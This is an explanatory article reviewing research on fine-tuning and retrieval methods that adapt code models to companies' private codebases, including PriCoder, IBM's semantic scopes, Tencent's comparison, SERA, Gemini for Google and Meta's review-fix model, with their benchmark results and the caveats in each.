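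A new internal library may have few callers to train on. Zhang and colleagues found that training on a library's own source code made models worse at using it. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B the name, signature and description of each function in ndonnx, one of the two libraries from their oracle test, and trained it to write the function's code. This gave the model practice in writing the library's functions but not in calling them. Its pass@1 on ndonnx tasks fell from 23.37% to 19.76%. The same training on numba-cuda, the other library, lowered it from 16.04% to 2.41%.

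Zhang and colleagues' method, PriCoder, has a model write its own exercises, each with a task and a solution that calls the library. Simply asking for exercises works badly. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete ndonnx documentation and asked for 200 exercises, 74% of them used fewer than four of the library's functions, and 46% had obvious runtime errors. The ndonnx benchmark tasks need more functions than that on average, so a model trained on these exercises would mostly practise tasks that are too simple, and would often learn mistakes.

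### From single functions to combined tasks

PriCoder begins with simple exercises. It draws between one and five functions from the library, puts their specifications in the prompt, and asks the model for a task and a solution based on them. To cover the whole library, it favours functions that appear in few exercises so far. If c accepted exercises already use a function, its weight in the draw is

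w = 1 / (c + 1)^0.7

A function that no exercise uses has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.20 when 9 exercises use it and to 0.04 when 99 do. In a single draw, an unused function is therefore five times as likely to be picked as one used in 9 exercises, and 25 times as likely as one used in 99.

PriCoder then picks two or three finished exercises and asks the model to combine them into a harder one. For the `pricing` library, one exercise might be to find the trading day for an order, and another to look up an item's price on a given day. The model could combine them into a task to add up a customer's orders from several markets. The new exercise can become part of a later one. The final training set contains two combined exercises for every simple one.

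### Three filters

Every new exercise has to pass three checks before PriCoder keeps it or builds on it. A parser checks that the solution is valid Python. PriCoder then runs the solution on at least three tests, which the model also writes. Finally, a language model judges whether the task is realistic and the solution completes it. The table shows the percentage of exercises that passed each check, out of those that reached it, when three small models wrote exercises for ndonnx.

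| Model | Valid Python | Passed its tests | Approved by the judge | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.89 | 43.74 | 97.62 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 85.58 | 14.91 | 98.02 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.16 | 21.30 | 96.01 | 17 |

Running the code removes far more exercises than any other step, so a company needs a safe place to run its library. The pricing library, for example, would need a test database of prices.

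Since the same model writes the solution and the tests, both could contain the same misunderstanding, but this seems to have been rare. Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 exercises that the judge had approved and found one that was invalid. Of 100 that it had rejected, 14 were valid.

### Results on ndonnx and numba-cuda

Each model trained with rank-16 LoRA on its own exercises, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. The training examples contained tasks and solutions but no specifications, so the model had to learn the functions. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training, with and without the exact specifications in the prompt.

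| Model and library | Untrained | Untrained, with specifications | Trained | Trained, with specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, ndonnx | 20.36 | 38.05 | 48.17 | 55.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ndonnx | 23.37 | 52.60 | 47.99 | 56.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ndonnx | 15.86 | 30.36 | 32.31 | 36.75 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, numba-cuda | 10.59 | 17.97 | 24.12 | 28.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, numba-cuda | 16.04 | 24.97 | 35.61 | 38.18 |
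| Llama 3.1 8B, numba-cuda | 8.13 | 13.10 | 23.58 | 27.75 |

Training raised pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5 scores by 13.53 to 31.66 points. In five of the six rows, the trained model without documentation scored higher than the untrained model with perfect documentation. The trained model with documentation scored highest in every row.

The models learned the library, not just the style of the tasks. Qwen scored 23.55% on ndonnx after training on exercises for numba-cuda, about the same as with no training. After training on ndonnx, the three models' ndonnx programs contained 62.15% of the required functions on average, up from 21.12%.

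The exercises also help without training. When Zhang and colleagues put four of them in the prompt as examples, Qwen improved on ndonnx by about three quarters as much as it did with training, but Llama by only 38% as much. A company that has generated such exercises could therefore try retrieving them for prompts before training a model on them.

Combining the trained models with ordinary documentation search often made them worse. Llama's score on ndonnx fell from 32.31% to 22.78% with the simplest search method, which found only 22.94% of the functions that the tasks needed. The training prompts also contained no documentation, so the models had not been trained to ignore irrelevant entries.

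### Contribution of each part

The researchers tested which parts of PriCoder matter by training Qwen on equally large sets of exercises made without the filters, without the gradual growth, or without either. Scores are pass@1 percentages.

| Exercises | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.37 | 16.04 |
| Without growth or filters | 32.96 | 17.91 |
| With growth only | 43.85 | 28.45 |
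| With filters only | 44.85 | 32.57 |
| With both | 47.99 | 35.61 |

Either growth or the filters alone provides most of the benefit. Without both, the exercises for ndonnx used only 72 of its 179 functions. With the filters alone, they used all 179, but each exercise used only about two functions on average, compared with 3.70 in the complete method.

Fine-tuning on just 1,000 exercises raised DeepSeek-Coder's pass@5 on ndonnx from 33.3% to 50.6%, and using 40,000 raised it to 68.5%. The exact sampling weight matters much less, as drawing every function with equal probability lowered pass@5 by only 2.6 points.

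### Effects on general coding

Heavy training on narrow data can make a model lose general abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems that need neither library. Pass@1 fell in 10 of 12 comparisons. The average change across all 12 was a drop of 2.3 points, and the largest drop was 6.4 points.

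Documentation search lowered scores on the same problems much more, in one case by 31 points, because it added descriptions of irrelevant functions to the prompts. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage of PriCoder, but they ran the search on every problem, and a company could switch it off for tasks that don't involve the library.

### Semantic scopes at IBM

An established codebase contains plenty of examples, but somebody has to choose which pieces to train a model on. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Ulrich Finkler and colleagues at IBM automate this choice for two proprietary codebases, a 13-million-line database system in C and C++ and a 1.3-million-line Java platform for managing buildings and equipment.

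The developers of these products wanted to press a key and get the rest of the current piece of code, without writing a prompt or waiting more than a couple of seconds. They thought trimming an overlong suggestion was about as much work as writing the code themselves.

A semantic scope is a stretch of code that belongs together by meaning, such as the arguments of a function call or the body of a loop. In Java and C++, it usually coincides with the text between two matching brackets, so software can find it easily. Finkler and colleagues kept scopes of 50 to 1,000 bytes that had at least 200 bytes of code before them. They cut the text at the start of each scope to make a training pair. In the wholesaler's code, one pair could look like this:

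```python
# Query: up to 3,000 bytes of earlier code, ending with
for order in orders:

# Label:
    day = load_calendar(order.market).trade_day(order.placed_at)
    total += pricing.price_on(order.item, day)
```

Every label ends with an end-of-text marker. Training counts only errors in the label, which teaches the model to finish the scope and then stop. Additional pairs begin at a random point inside a scope, because a developer may ask for a suggestion halfway through a line.

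The researchers and developers chose 173 test cases for the database system and 156 for the Java platform, all from files they had left out of training completely. Code within a single file is so repetitive that training on other parts of a test file gave scores better than the model's performance in the developers' actual experience.

### Better code and shorter suggestions

Finkler and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn a suggestion into the original code, first for the whole suggestion and then after cutting it off wherever the count was lowest. The second count measures how good the beginning of the suggestion is, regardless of what follows. The table gives results for Granite-8B, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, on the database system. Lower numbers are better, and the bottom row is the average over all test cases.

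| Code to complete | Tests | Untuned, best cut | Retrieval, best cut | Fine-tuned, best cut | Untuned, whole | Fine-tuned, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function call arguments | 80 | 84 | 82 | 42 | 9,834 | 45 |
| Logging call | 36 | 347 | 170 | 129 | 9,783 | 144 |
| Function body | 16 | 404 | 338 | 321 | 8,631 | 1,266 |
| `for` body | 14 | 284 | 301 | 238 | 10,942 | 815 |
| `if` body | 14 | 188 | 194 | 229 | 10,174 | 239 |
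| `else` body | 13 | 186 | 171 | 189 | 10,260 | 189 |
| All | 173 | 201 | 157 | 128 | 9,861 | 267 |

Fine-tuning reduced the average number of edits needed for whole suggestions by 97%, but nearly all of this reduction came from stopping at the right place, where the untuned model kept writing. Retrieval did not solve this problem, and whole suggestions made with it needed slightly more edits than the untuned model's. A code editor could remove much of the extra code without any training by cutting the suggestion off at the matching bracket.

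The best-cut scores, where lower is better, are a better measure of what the model learned about the codebase. They fell by 36% on average, and improved most for logging calls and function arguments, where the company's code follows fixed patterns. For `if` and `else` bodies, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned one. The results on the Java platform were similar. The score for function arguments fell from 40 to 21, while the score for `else` bodies rose from 60 to 78. The contents of these branches depend on what the program is supposed to do, which often can't be inferred from older code.

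One logging call shows how much a model can learn from these patterns. The call takes several fixed arguments in a particular order, followed by a list of variables to record between two special markers. The fine-tuned Granite model took about a second to fill in usable values for all the required arguments and add three of the four variables. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 15 times as many parameters, took at least 30 seconds, got three required arguments and one variable right, and left out the markers.

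However, GPT-OSS-120B saw only the earlier part of the same file. A coding agent would have searched for other logging calls and could have copied their format. The researchers also left GPT-OSS out of their main comparison because it needs a prompt written for each kind of completion. They did include Qwen2.5-72B, and the untuned 8-billion-parameter models were competitive with it, so greater size alone did not make up for missing knowledge of the codebase.

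### Fine-tuning against retrieval at Tencent

Finkler and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works better than retrieval when both use the same training pairs. But Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, conclude that retrieval works better, based on C++ code from the Tencent department that runs WeChat. They fine-tuned six models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 120,000 files and used the same files for retrieval. In each of 50,000 test cases, the models predicted the next line of code from the 20 lines before it. The table shows how often the prediction matched the original line exactly, averaged over the six models.

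| Method | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 24.79 |
| Retrieval with CodeBERT | 24.16 |
| Retrieval with CoCoSoDa | 49.17 |
| Retrieval with BM25 | 53.76 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.20 |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval with BM25 | 57.43 |

Whether retrieval beats fine-tuning depends on the quality of the search. Retrieval with CodeBERT was useless, while retrieval with BM25 or with CoCoSoDa, an embedding model trained for code search, beat fine-tuning. The IBM team used a small embedding model designed for ordinary sentences, which may be why retrieval did so poorly in its study.

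The choice of test cases also matters. Wang and colleagues at Tencent removed duplicate files, but a test line could still have a near-copy in another file, where BM25 would find it. The IBM team checked that the correct answers did not appear in the training data. Tencent's test therefore probably favours retrieval more than IBM's, although developers do copy code between files in practice.

Retrieval also benefited more from additional code. Increasing the codebase from 90,000 to 120,000 files added 2.26 points for BM25 but only 0.35 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models forgot more than PriCoder's did, with their average HumanEval score falling from 44.72% to 33.95%. They had trained on about 400 million tokens of company code, far more than PriCoder's exercises contain.

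Fine-tuning takes longer to set up, while retrieval slows each request. Training took between 3.5 and 41.4 hours on eight A100 GPUs, while building the BM25 index took two minutes. But adding five retrieved pieces of code lengthened the average prompt from 246 tokens to about 2,500 and cut throughput from 4,031 tokens per second to 874. With thousands of developers requesting suggestions all day, the extra processing may cost more than training.

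### An agent trained on one repository

Finding and fixing a bug is a bigger task than completing a line or a loop. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent for a single repository. A larger teacher model worked on the code, and the smaller Qwen3-32B learned from a record of the teacher's searches, edits and reasoning.

The method, from the Allen Institute for AI, does not require the repository to have tests:

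1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction, such as that something nearby has a certain type of bug. It explores the code and makes a change.
2. It writes a description of this change in the style of a pull request.
3. In a fresh attempt, it sees only the description and tries to make the same change.
4. A program calculates what share of the lines changed in the original attempt also appears in the new one.

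A repeat attempt's score is the share of the original attempt's changed lines that it reproduces, so reproducing six of ten lines gives 0.6. For training on a single repository, Shen and colleagues kept repeat attempts that scored at least 0.5, along with some of the original attempts, which have no such score. A set of 8,000 records and the training together cost about $1,300 per repository.

They tested the method on three public Python projects from SWE-bench Verified. The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, which is about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For each project, they also tried removing records with very long edits or very long tool outputs. The table gives resolve rates in percent.

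| Project | Tasks | Trained on other code | Trained on the project, no length filter | Trained on the project, best filter | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 45.60 | 49.93 | 52.23 | 51.20 |
| Sympy | 75 | 48.89 | 46.67 | 51.11 | 48.89 |
| Sphinx | 44 | – | 32.29 | 37.14 | 43.51 |

Shen and colleagues say that a specialised model can match or exceed its teacher, but they rate their evidence for this as weak. The best filter differed between projects, and they identified it using the same tasks that produced the final scores, which tends to inflate those scores. Without a length filter, the trained model scored below its teacher on all three projects. It also scored lower when both models could use twice as much context (48% against 56% on Sympy). The evidence that specialised training beats training on other code is stronger, at least for Django.

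The teacher model in these experiments was well below the frontier, so the results do not establish the paper's further claim that any team could cheaply build a small model that outperforms frontier systems on its own codebase.

The researchers also did not test a private codebase, because they had no suitable tasks for one. Django, Sympy and Sphinx were probably in the base model's training data, which the researchers acknowledge may bias the results. Training could help more on private code, since the model has more to learn. But the teacher model would not have been trained on that code either, so its records might contain more mistakes.

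This matters because SERA barely checks for mistakes. In tests on a mixture of projects, records with a score of zero were as useful for training as perfect ones, probably because the model was mainly learning how to search and edit, which even a failed attempt can demonstrate. But in PriCoder's exercises, an incorrect call teaches the model something false about the library, and removing the filters clearly lowered the model's scores. Training on a private repository has to teach both how to search and edit and how to call the code correctly, so it may need stricter checks than SERA used.

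### Retraining as the code changes

If the wholesaler renames `price_on`, a developer can correct the instruction file in a minute. A fine-tuned model will keep writing the old name until somebody retrains it or puts the new name in its context.

Most of PriCoder's computing time goes into writing the exercises. For ndonnx, this took 15 to 27 hours on eight graphics processors, while training took about 40 minutes or less on two. After a change to the library, a company could rerun the existing exercises, discard those that fail, and write new ones only for the functions that changed. It could also reuse the exercises to train other models. Training on exercises written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score on ndonnx from 24.62% to 53.20%.

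When IBM fine-tuned its models, small changes in the training settings sometimes had a large effect on the results, and switching to a new version of the same base model sometimes made them much worse. The team traced much of this to rounding errors, which it reduced by running part of the training at higher numerical precision.

In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding retraining by using a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes a numerical summary of a repository and produces a LoRA adapter for it. They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had to fill in the expected values in the tests of public Python projects.

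An ordinary adapter trained separately for each project gave the exact value in 64.0% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the untuned model and 48.0% with retrieval. These scores may be too high because the training and test examples were drawn at random from the same projects and could come from the same file. The hypernetwork's result is more convincing because it comes from 52 projects excluded from its training. On those projects, its adapters reached 63.8%, compared with 45.7% for the untuned model.

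A second version updates the adapter after every commit, using only the changed code. It scored 60.3% on tasks from the history of unseen projects, 5.2 points more than a single adapter shared by all projects. A company could in principle train such a network on public code and apply it to its own private code, but nobody has yet shown that this works for larger models or for writing whole functions.

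### Keeping the model on site

Some companies cannot send their code to an outside provider. Wang and colleagues say that privacy rules out commercial code-completion services for WeChat's code. IBM chose 8-billion-parameter models partly because they are easy to run on a company's own hardware. SERA's model needs one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

A specialised agent also depends on the software around it. Shen and colleagues trained theirs with SWE-agent's tools, and it works much worse in a harness that names tools or formats their results differently. To use it in Claude Code, they had to write a program that translates between the two harnesses. Even then, the agent sometimes tried to call a submission tool that only SWE-agent has.

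A small fine-tuned model is a sensible choice for suggestions while typing because it responds in about a second and needs no long prompt. The case is weaker for larger tasks, where a company could run a bigger open model on site and let it search the code. None of these studies compares a fine-tuned small model with a current agent on the same private codebase. None trains a model close in size to the leading ones either, though Google has done so with its internal data.

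## Gemini for Google, a model trained further on internal data

Gemini for Google is a version of Gemini, Google's family of general models, trained further on about a trillion tokens of the company's engineering data. That is roughly 2,500 times the amount of company code used to fine-tune Tencent's models, about 400 million tokens. Kini and colleagues described the model in May 2026, along with a randomised test on 29,000 Google developers. Google had tried the idea before with an internal model called Goose, which it said it had trained on 25 years of the company's engineering expertise. *Google DeepMind Gemini*, a timeline of the Gemini models, lists Goose under February 2024.

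### What makes Google's code unfamiliar

Google's developers work in one enormous repository, google3, and build on in-house systems where most companies would use open-source software. Their programs store files in Colossus, query databases through F1 and run on Borg, which assigns work to machines in the data centres. The developers write code in an editor called Cider and discuss each change in a review tool called Critique.

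Some of these names will have appeared in a general model's training data, because Google has published research papers on Borg, F1 and several other systems. A paper on Borg explains its design, but a developer also needs the right import and the right build rule, which tells Google's tools what other code a program depends on. Those details appear only in google3.

### Six kinds of data

The training data covers much more than finished code. Kini and colleagues sort it into six kinds and give a sample mixture:

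| Kind of data | What it contains | Share of the sample mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Code that Google developers wrote, often with a piece cut out for the model to fill in | 25% |
| Activity timelines | The tools, searches and documentation that developers used during a task | 23% |
| Issues and fixes | Build errors, failed tests and bugs, with the edits that fixed them | 22% |
| Change generation | Descriptions of changes and review comments, with the resulting edits | 20% |
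| Knowledge | Design documents, API references and questions answered by colleagues | 5% |
| Logs and performance | Traces of running services, and edits that made services faster | 5% |

The percentages are only an illustration. To find the real mixture, the team trained smaller models on different combinations, then used the best combination for the large models.

Three quarters of the sample mixture is not plain code, and most of that portion shows developers changing code or correcting mistakes. Google could assemble such data because it had recorded its developers' work for years. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* describes logs of individual edits, build results, pasted code and fixes made after a reviewer's comment. A company that keeps only its commit history has no record of the failed attempts between finished changes.

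### How a review comment or a repaired build becomes an example

Suppose a reviewer at the wholesaler reads the first version of the monthly statement, which uses the home market's calendar for every order. The reviewer leaves a comment, and the developer corrects the code:

```diff
Comment: Foreign orders need their own market's calendar.

-    calendar = load_calendar("home")
+    calendar = load_calendar(order.market)
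```

Google turns such an exchange into three pieces: the original code, the comment and the final code. The model sees the first two and learns to predict the difference Δ between the old code and the new:

P(Δ | original code, comment)

As in IBM's method, training counts errors only in the part that the model has to predict, here the changed tokens.

Review comments are valuable because they are one of the few places where developers write conventions down. A model that trains on hundreds of similar comments, each correcting one program, could learn the general rule even if no document contains it. Kini and colleagues did not test separately how many of Google's conventions the model had learned.

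Repaired builds need no reviewer. Google's editor saves a series of snapshots while a developer types. In the paper's example, the program fails to build at snapshot 2 and builds successfully at snapshot 5. The edits between the two become the answer, and the error message takes the place of the comment:

P(Δ | broken code, error message)

This produced millions of examples without anyone labelling them. At the wholesaler, a developer might call `get_price`, get an error and change the name to `price_on`. The pair would contain the wrong name, which a general model is likely to guess, and its correction. Some pairs will also include unrelated edits from the same few minutes, and a program that builds may still be wrong.

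For code completion, Google split files into a beginning, a middle and an end, and put the middle last. A model that writes from left to right then processes the code on both sides of the gap before filling it.

### Why the first attempt failed

The team first tried continued pretraining, in which it trained an already pretrained Gemini model further on internal data. The resulting model did well on Google's existing code but showed severe catastrophic forgetting.

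Google then mixed some of Gemini's original pretraining data into the internal data, a technique called data replay, so that training kept reinforcing what the model already knew. It also started from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before pretraining was complete. This approach is called mid-training, because the specialised data comes late in pretraining and before the model learns to follow instructions. The table gives pass@1 in percent on three kinds of general coding problem.

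| Model | Data science | Code from a plain-language description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Mid-training with replay | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

Continued pretraining halved the model's score for writing code from a description and cut its competitive programming score to almost zero. Mid-training with replay reduced this forgetting, and the model kept 94% of its original code-writing score and 72% of its competitive programming score.

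The published comparison adds replay and starts from an earlier checkpoint at the same time, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Kini and colleagues do not explain why the earlier start helps. A likely reason is that developers usually make the training steps smaller towards the end of pretraining so that the weights settle. Learning a trillion new tokens would then disturb weights that had already settled on public data, whereas an earlier checkpoint can settle on public and internal data together.

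LoRA trains far fewer parameters and would have taken less compute, but the team judged that such a small update could not hold this much new material.

### Overloaded experts and broken tool calls

Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Training normally encourages the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, because each expert can process only a limited number at a time.

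Google's internal data is far more uniform than the web, and the router sent too much of it to the same experts, which did not process tokens beyond their limits. Scores on the team's tests stopped improving about 45% of the way through training. The team solved this by customising the routing but published no details, so another company that trains a mixture-of-experts model on its own code would have to find its own solution.

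A second problem came from a dataset meant to improve reasoning. For old changes in google3, the team reconstructed the steps a developer might have taken, such as searching for a function, opening a file and planning the next step. Training on these reconstructions made the finished model worse at calling tools, which is a serious problem for a coding agent. Tool calls must follow an exact format, and the wordier style the model had learned interfered with this. Shen and colleagues' agent, trained on one harness's tools, had similar trouble in another harness.

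Early attempts to store other internal data in custom formats also caused problems later in training. The team eventually converted its data to the format of Gemini's pretraining data.

After mid-training, the model went through Gemini's usual instruction training, with internal examples added. These included database queries, code migrations, questions from Google's internal chatbots, and logs of developers accepting, rejecting or rewriting suggestions from an AI tool in Cider.

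### Small gains on benchmarks

Kini and colleagues compared the finished model with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. They published the ratios of the two models' scores but not the scores themselves. A ratio of 1.05 means the finished model scored 5% higher.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ratio to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Google SWE Tasks | Everyday engineering work at Google | 1.05 |
| Google Code Transformations | Edits to Google's code | 1.04 |
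| SWE-bench Verified | Real problems from public Python projects | 1.05 |
| Aider Polyglot, edit blocks | Edits written as search-and-replace blocks | 1.13 |
| Aider Polyglot, unified diff | Edits written as a list of changed lines | 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench, unit tests | General programming | 0.97 |
| IMO AnswerBench | Competition mathematics | 0.94 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 0.84 |

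The model improved as much on SWE-bench Verified as on Google's own tasks, although knowing Google's libraries doesn't help with public Python projects. Some of the improvement on internal tasks therefore probably comes from general practice at changing existing code.

A study of another company's model supports this explanation. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, fine-tuned a 92-billion-parameter model on 4,572 recorded sessions in which an agent reorganised code in public Python projects. Nearly all the tasks were to rename something throughout a project. The training raised the model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 62.00% to 66.97%, even though it did not include fixing bugs. Practice in finding and consistently changing every use of a name evidently helps with other work too.

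Kini and colleagues write that the base model's fundamental intelligence was preserved. That overstates the result, since the further-trained model scored 16% lower on Humanity's Last Exam, but weaker performance in other fields is acceptable in an assistant for programmers.

### The test with 29,000 developers

In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to the specialised model or to ordinary Gemini without telling them which they had. The developers used their assigned model mainly as a coding agent in their editors. Pro models accounted for 97% of the usage, and smaller, faster Flash models for the rest. The analysis covers seven working days.

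| Measure | Change with Gemini for Google |
|---|---|
| Iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Time per turn | −8.9% |
| Share of suggested code blocks that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Share of suggested lines that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Submitted changes that used the agent | +11% to +14% |
| Share of accepted code that survived into the final submission | +16.8% |

These are relative changes too, so if developers had accepted 60% of ordinary Gemini's code blocks, they would have accepted 62.7% of the specialised model's. Kini and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant but give no margins of error.

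The first measure is somewhat unclear. The paper presents it as fewer rounds of conversation between developer and agent. But a turn usually means one request and everything the agent does in response, so the iterations may be the agent's own steps within it. In that case, the average step took longer with the specialised model, by a factor of about

(1 − 0.089) / (1 − 0.231) ≈ 1.18.

The agent took fewer steps, but saved less time than the 23.1% suggests.

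The gains in acceptance and survival multiply. Developers accepted more of the suggested code and kept more of what they had accepted, so the share of suggested code that reached the final submission rose by about

1.045 · 1.168 − 1 ≈ 22%.

### Why the live gains were larger

The 4.5% rise in acceptance is close to the 4% to 5% gains on internal benchmarks. The other gains were larger, especially the drop in iterations, the rise in survival and the 11% to 14% rise in submitted changes that used the agent.

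Small improvements can compound when an agent has to get several things right. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if five details are correct, such as an import, a build rule and the arguments of a call. If the specialised model is 5% more likely to get each one right, its chance of success is 1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28 times as high. The average number of attempts needed to succeed then falls by 1 − 1/1.28 ≈ 22%. This assumes each attempt starts afresh, whereas a real agent keeps the parts that already work, so the true effect could be smaller. More successful attempts would also give developers more changes to submit.

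Survival depends on what developers do with a suggestion after accepting it. A developer may accept code that looks right and passes its tests, then rewrite half of it an hour later because it uses an outdated helper or ignores the team's conventions. Most benchmarks score only the model's first answer, so they miss these later edits. The specialised model had also trained on logs of what Google's developers kept and rewrote, which is close to what the live test measured.

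Part of the measured difference may come from the experiment itself. The specialised model was apparently already in use, because developers moved to ordinary Gemini complained of a drop in quality and looked for ways to get the old model back. They had not been told about the switch, so their complaints are good evidence that the two models really differed. But they had also learned to write requests that suited the specialised model, Google may have adjusted the agent's instructions to it, and seven days gave the developers little time to adapt. Any developers who did get the specialised model back would have made the two groups more alike and reduced the measured difference.

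### What code search the two groups had

Kini and colleagues do not describe the agent's search tools. The experiment changed the model, so both groups probably had the same tools, but the quality of those tools affects how to interpret the result.

Ordinary Gemini needed many more turns to write internal build rules and imports correctly. An agent with good code search can usually copy these from a neighbouring file. If Google's agent searched well, the further training saved it the steps of looking them up. If it searched badly, better search might have achieved much of the same improvement at much lower cost.

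For brevity, the paper omits a quantitative comparison with retrieval. Results from small models conflict. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, from IBM, found fine-tuning better than retrieval, while the Tencent team found the opposite.

The case for training is clearest when there is no time to search. Google's Smart Paste feature adapts pasted code to its surroundings, such as by correcting variable names and imports, and must respond within milliseconds. Tens of thousands of developers use it every day and accept 45% of its suggestions. About 58% of the characters it writes are still there half an hour later.

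### Migrations and faster code

Google also uses the model for large maintenance jobs. It had to change the user and campaign IDs in its advertising software from 32 to 64 bits before the 32-bit numbers ran out. AI wrote 80% of the code changes that developers submitted, and Google estimates that the work took half as long as it would have by hand. In another project, the model converted 5,359 test files from an old version of the JUnit testing library to a newer one in three months. Developers committed about 87% of the generated code unchanged, and human review was the main bottleneck.

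A system called ECO looks for slow patterns in Google's code and has the model rewrite them. It has made more than 6,400 changes, which by Google's estimate save the equivalent of 500,000 processor cores per quarter. The model learned from earlier edits that had made services faster, so its training data closely matches this task.

These projects show that the model is useful, but not how much the internal training contributes, because none of the published figures compares it with an ordinary model doing the same job. Replacing one JUnit version with another is a well-documented task that a general model could also do, while the rewrites in ECO probably depend more on internal libraries.

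### Meta's model for review comments

Meta trained a model on similar data for a narrower purpose, to suggest code that resolves a reviewer's comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta continued pretraining its open model Llama 3.1 70B on internal code, then fine-tuned one version on 2,900 pairs of comments and fixes and another on 64,000.

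To build the larger set, about seven contract workers spent 14 weeks labelling 18,000 pairs as suitable or unsuitable. A small model trained to imitate their judgements then added another 46,000 pairs in less than a day.

The table compares the two versions with GPT-4o, which had no training on Meta's code. An exact match means the resulting file is identical to the engineer's version. The last column shows how often the author used the suggested fix when a comment called for a code change.

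| Model | Exact matches on 206 test cases | Fixes that authors used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.22% | 10.53% |
| Llama, 2,900 pairs | 63.11% | 16.13% |
| Llama, 64,000 pairs | 67.96% | 19.75% |

As at Google, the improvement was much larger in daily use than on a benchmark. The best model's exact-match score was 15% higher than GPT-4o's, a difference of 18 test cases, but engineers used its fixes almost twice as often. However, Meta introduced the three models one after another between autumn 2024 and March 2025 instead of assigning them at random, so changes in the engineers' work or habits over those months could account for some of the increase. Its randomised trials compared GPT-4o with no AI.

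In one example, a reviewer asked for the code to check that a key exists before using it. GPT-4o wrote a working check with an old PHP function. The trained models used the modern equivalents in Hack, the language that Meta developed from PHP. Hack is public, so GPT-4o's training data may well have covered the newer functions but not Meta's engineers' preference for them. A sentence in the prompt stating that preference might have prevented this mistake, but GPT-4o received only the file, the reviewer's comment and the lines the comment referred to.

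### Models that companies build for themselves

Ebrahimi and colleagues' 92-billion-parameter model goes further than Meta's in that an unnamed international technology company pretrained it from scratch. More than 100,000 of the company's developers now use it. The researchers do not disclose the full training mixture, so readers cannot tell from the model's results how much internal code helped.

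Full rounds of further training are so expensive that Google runs them on a schedule. Between rounds, teams test new datasets by briefly fine-tuning the existing model and checking whether it gets worse at anything. After fine-tuning on the refactoring data, the model passed most of these checks but got worse at building whole projects from scratch in two of four harnesses.

A custom model also has to keep up with general ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite resolve rates of 96% to 97% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, about 30 points higher than their own model scored after the additional training. The harnesses differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GLM 5.3, the open model that produced their training examples, reached 95.4%, and a company could run it on its own machines.

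Starting from a strong open model avoids much of this problem. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of that name, did so for its coding agent, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. One test it used to choose the model was perplexity on an internal codebase, which measures how well a model predicts existing code. For n tokens,

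perplexity = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The wholesaler could run this test on its own code in an afternoon, without writing any tasks. But most of its code is ordinary Python, which every model predicts well, so a model could score well overall and still predict `get_price` wherever the code uses `price_on`.

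### Who could repeat Google's method

Kini and colleagues present their work as a blueprint for other organisations, which can follow parts of it. Any company with a code review system can pair comments with fixes, as Meta did, and many could start recording failed and repaired builds.

The training itself is harder to copy. Mid-training needs a checkpoint from before the end of pretraining, and replay needs some of the original data. Google has both because it made the base model. Many developers of open models release only the final weights. A company building on those weights would have to use continued pretraining, the approach that failed at Google, and find public code to replace the original data. Few companies have close to a trillion tokens of engineering records either. Training on less data would probably cause less forgetting, but it would also teach the model less.

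### Whether newer general models have closed the gap

The live test used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its baseline. Gemini 3 was already out when Kini and colleagues published, but their internal tests were most complete for 2.5. Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon. Dent (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* that it has top benchmark scores in coding. Nobody has published a comparison between Gemini for Google and a current general model on Google's code.

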